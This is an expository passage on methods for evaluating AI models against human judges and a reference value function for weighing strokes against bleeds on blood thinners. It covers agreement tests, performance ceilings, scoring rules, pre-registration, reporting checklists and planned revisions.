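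Calderon and colleagues' test needs the same judges to answer many of the same cases, but each clinician in the Glycemia Risk Index study ranked only 15 of the 225 records. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for such designs. It repeatedly draws three human answers per case, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows the replacement to increase disagreement by at most a tenth. In the paper's simulations, even random answers could pass when human agreement was below 0.1 on a scale like kappa, so the paper recommends the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. ValuePrism's physicians, whose agreement was 0.244, would only just meet that minimum.

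The test also favours the majority. In the simulations with two camps, an AI that followed the larger camp usually passed, but one that followed the smaller camp rarely passed when the larger one dominated. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test within each group if the aim is to represent different perspectives.

A model can score above individual humans simply because an average rating is easier to match than one person's rating. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI system's ratings of scientific figures fell within one point of the average human rating 93% of the time, while two humans fell within one point of each other 72% of the time. It warns against concluding from such results that the system is superhuman.

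In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI grader rated 168 images. The AI's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the mean of all four people's ratings, and each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the mean of the other three. A fairer comparison for the AI is a fifth person, whose ratings should correlate at about 0.64 with the mean of all four if the people are interchangeable. The AI therefore agreed with the group slightly more than a typical person would.

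But the AI was still far from perfect. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes the score of a typical judge from the higher score of an ideal model that predicts the underlying average without noise. For the image ratings, the ideal model's score is about 0.90. A team should report both numbers, because a model can beat a typical human judge and still fall well short of the best possible score.

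The ceiling can also be wrong. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each case's judges into two groups, calculates the ceiling from one group and scores models against the other. If a model beats the ceiling by a clear margin, the researchers look for an error, such as leaked answers, before they consider superhuman performance as an explanation.

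### Choosing a scoring rule

The team should *choose the scoring rule* before it sees any model's answers, just as the researchers behind the new UK QALY weights set their criteria for choosing a statistical model in advance. The choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose the team uses the first camp's function, in which a stroke is as bad as four bleeds, and a model behaves as if a stroke were only as bad as two. Each drug in the table prevents 10 strokes. The model also rates how good each drug is, in the same units as the function.

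| Scoring rule | Drugs that cause 5, 10, 15, 50 or 60 bleeds | Drugs that cause 22, 26, 30, 34 or 38 bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement on whether to give the drug | 100% | 0% |
| Gap in the share of weight on strokes, estimated from choices | anywhere from 0 to 20 points | at least 11 points |

The correlation is perfect because the model rates every drug exactly 20 points lower than the function does, and a constant difference does not affect correlation. Yet the model would refuse all five drugs in the last column, which the function favours.

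Agreement on choices is easy to understand and close to what matters to patients, but it depends heavily on which cases are included. It also counts a disagreement over a near-tie as much as one over a clearly harmful drug. The team can reduce the second problem by weighting each disagreement by the difference in value between the two options.

The gap between weights describes the model, but the team can estimate it only from cases that separate the values. The gap can be zero for a model that has the right weights on average but answers erratically. If the model refuses any drug that causes more than 20 bleeds, without weighing bleeds against strokes, the estimated weight of a stroke relative to a bleed will be 2 when drugs prevent 10 strokes and 1 when they prevent 20.

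A team could reasonably report agreement as its main result, with separate figures for cases on which the panel was united or divided. It could also report the estimated weights and use perturbation tests to find the number of bleeds at which the model changes its advice. Correlation is useful mainly for detecting a model that has misunderstood the task.

Whichever rule it uses, the team should say how uncertain the score is. If a model agrees with the function on 70% of 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

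Han and Kim show how a team can prove that it fixed its rules in advance. Before their evaluation, they sealed the rubrics, grader settings and sample in a file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They also listed and dated every change to their original plan. One change loosened an entry check after a grader produced a tie that the old check didn't allow.

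### Scope, reporting and revisions

Next, the team should *publish the scope*. The developers of the Glycemia Risk Index did this when they ruled out its use for children and pregnant women until further testing. The blood thinner function might cover adults who can state their own priorities, but not people with dementia. The team should also state whose values the numbers represent. *The QALY is ableist* warns against mistaking the public's values for patients' assessments of their own lives.

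*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 35 things that a report of any health consensus study should include. They include how the organisers recruited the panel, how they defined consensus and why, which items they changed or removed, what part patients played, and whether the steering committee influenced the decisions.

Their own study shows why the last of these matters. They required 80% agreement in at least two rounds of voting. The item on reporting the role of patients and the public got 87.5% in the first round but only 73.1% and 76.0% in the next two, so it failed. The steering committee then restored it by a vote of 11 to 0. The committee had a good argument. Patients now commonly take part in setting research priorities, and only five of the 51 panellists in the last round identified as patients, patient partners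 or carers. But the committee overruled the panel, and readers can judge that decision only because the paper describes it.

ACCORD covers reporting, so a study with a badly chosen panel can satisfy every item. It also has no items on AI models. Bean and colleagues' checklist helps to fill that gap. They advise benchmark builders to define what they are measuring, control for unrelated skills, keep some test items private, and analyse the models' errors. Only 53% of the benchmarks in their review presented evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

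Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the problem directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A test about blood thinners could likewise reflect reasoning ability if a weak model gives bad advice because it misreads the numbers. The team can check for this by including some drugs that reduce both strokes and bleeds. A model that refuses those drugs has a problem that no weighting of strokes against bleeds can explain. The paper's results are also a reason to compare the function with another one meant to measure the same values.

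Finally, the team should *plan revisions*. It can list in advance the events that would trigger one, such as a new antidote that makes bleeds less dangerous. It should also be ready to correct errors quickly, as the American transplant network did with the blood type points for donor lungs. Each version needs a number and a date. When the function changes, the team should rescore the models' old answers under the new version, so that readers don't mistake a change in the weights for a change in the models.

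### Where the medical analogy weakens

The Apgar score has five fixed signs, but a chatbot can answer a question about blood thinners by asking whether the patient often falls, suggesting a different drug, or advising a second opinion. Any of these may be better than a yes or a no. A reference value function can score such replies only if someone first works out what they imply for the patient, which also takes judgment. ValuePrism avoids this difficulty by offering two options and making it hard to put off the decision. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes gathering information, consulting others and negotiating.

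Medical indices also differ in whether anyone can check them against later events. The APACHE team could see from patient deaths that it had given sodium too much weight, but counting strokes and bleeds can't show how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke. QALY and disability weights have the same limitation, and people have disputed them for years. They are closer precedents for a value function than the mortality-based indices are, so the success of those indices gives little reason to be confident in one.

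The team can still check whether judges stand by their weights once they see the consequences. The committee that allocates donor lungs could look at simulated deaths under different weights. The blood thinner team could likewise tell the first ten judges how many extra bleeds their weights would cause across a city, and tell the others how many extra strokes theirs would allow. It could then ask both groups whether they want to change their answers.

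The last difference is that a model may have learned the index during training. Doctors learn indices too, but publishing the APACHE formula doesn't change a patient's blood pressure. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers. This helps less when the model has learned the formula, because the formula gives the right answer to every new case.

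Secrecy also conflicts with the case for publishing the weights before any model answers. As a partial solution, the team can publish the function's digital fingerprint before the test and the function itself afterward, so that readers can confirm that nobody adjusted it. This works for only one round of models, because later ones may train on the published function.

Learning the function is a problem mainly if the model applies it to a table of numbers but weighs the harms differently when a frightened patient describes them. To detect this, the team can present the same trade-offs as ordinary conversations and estimate the weights again. If the two sets of weights differ, the weights from the conversations are the better guide to the advice patients will get.
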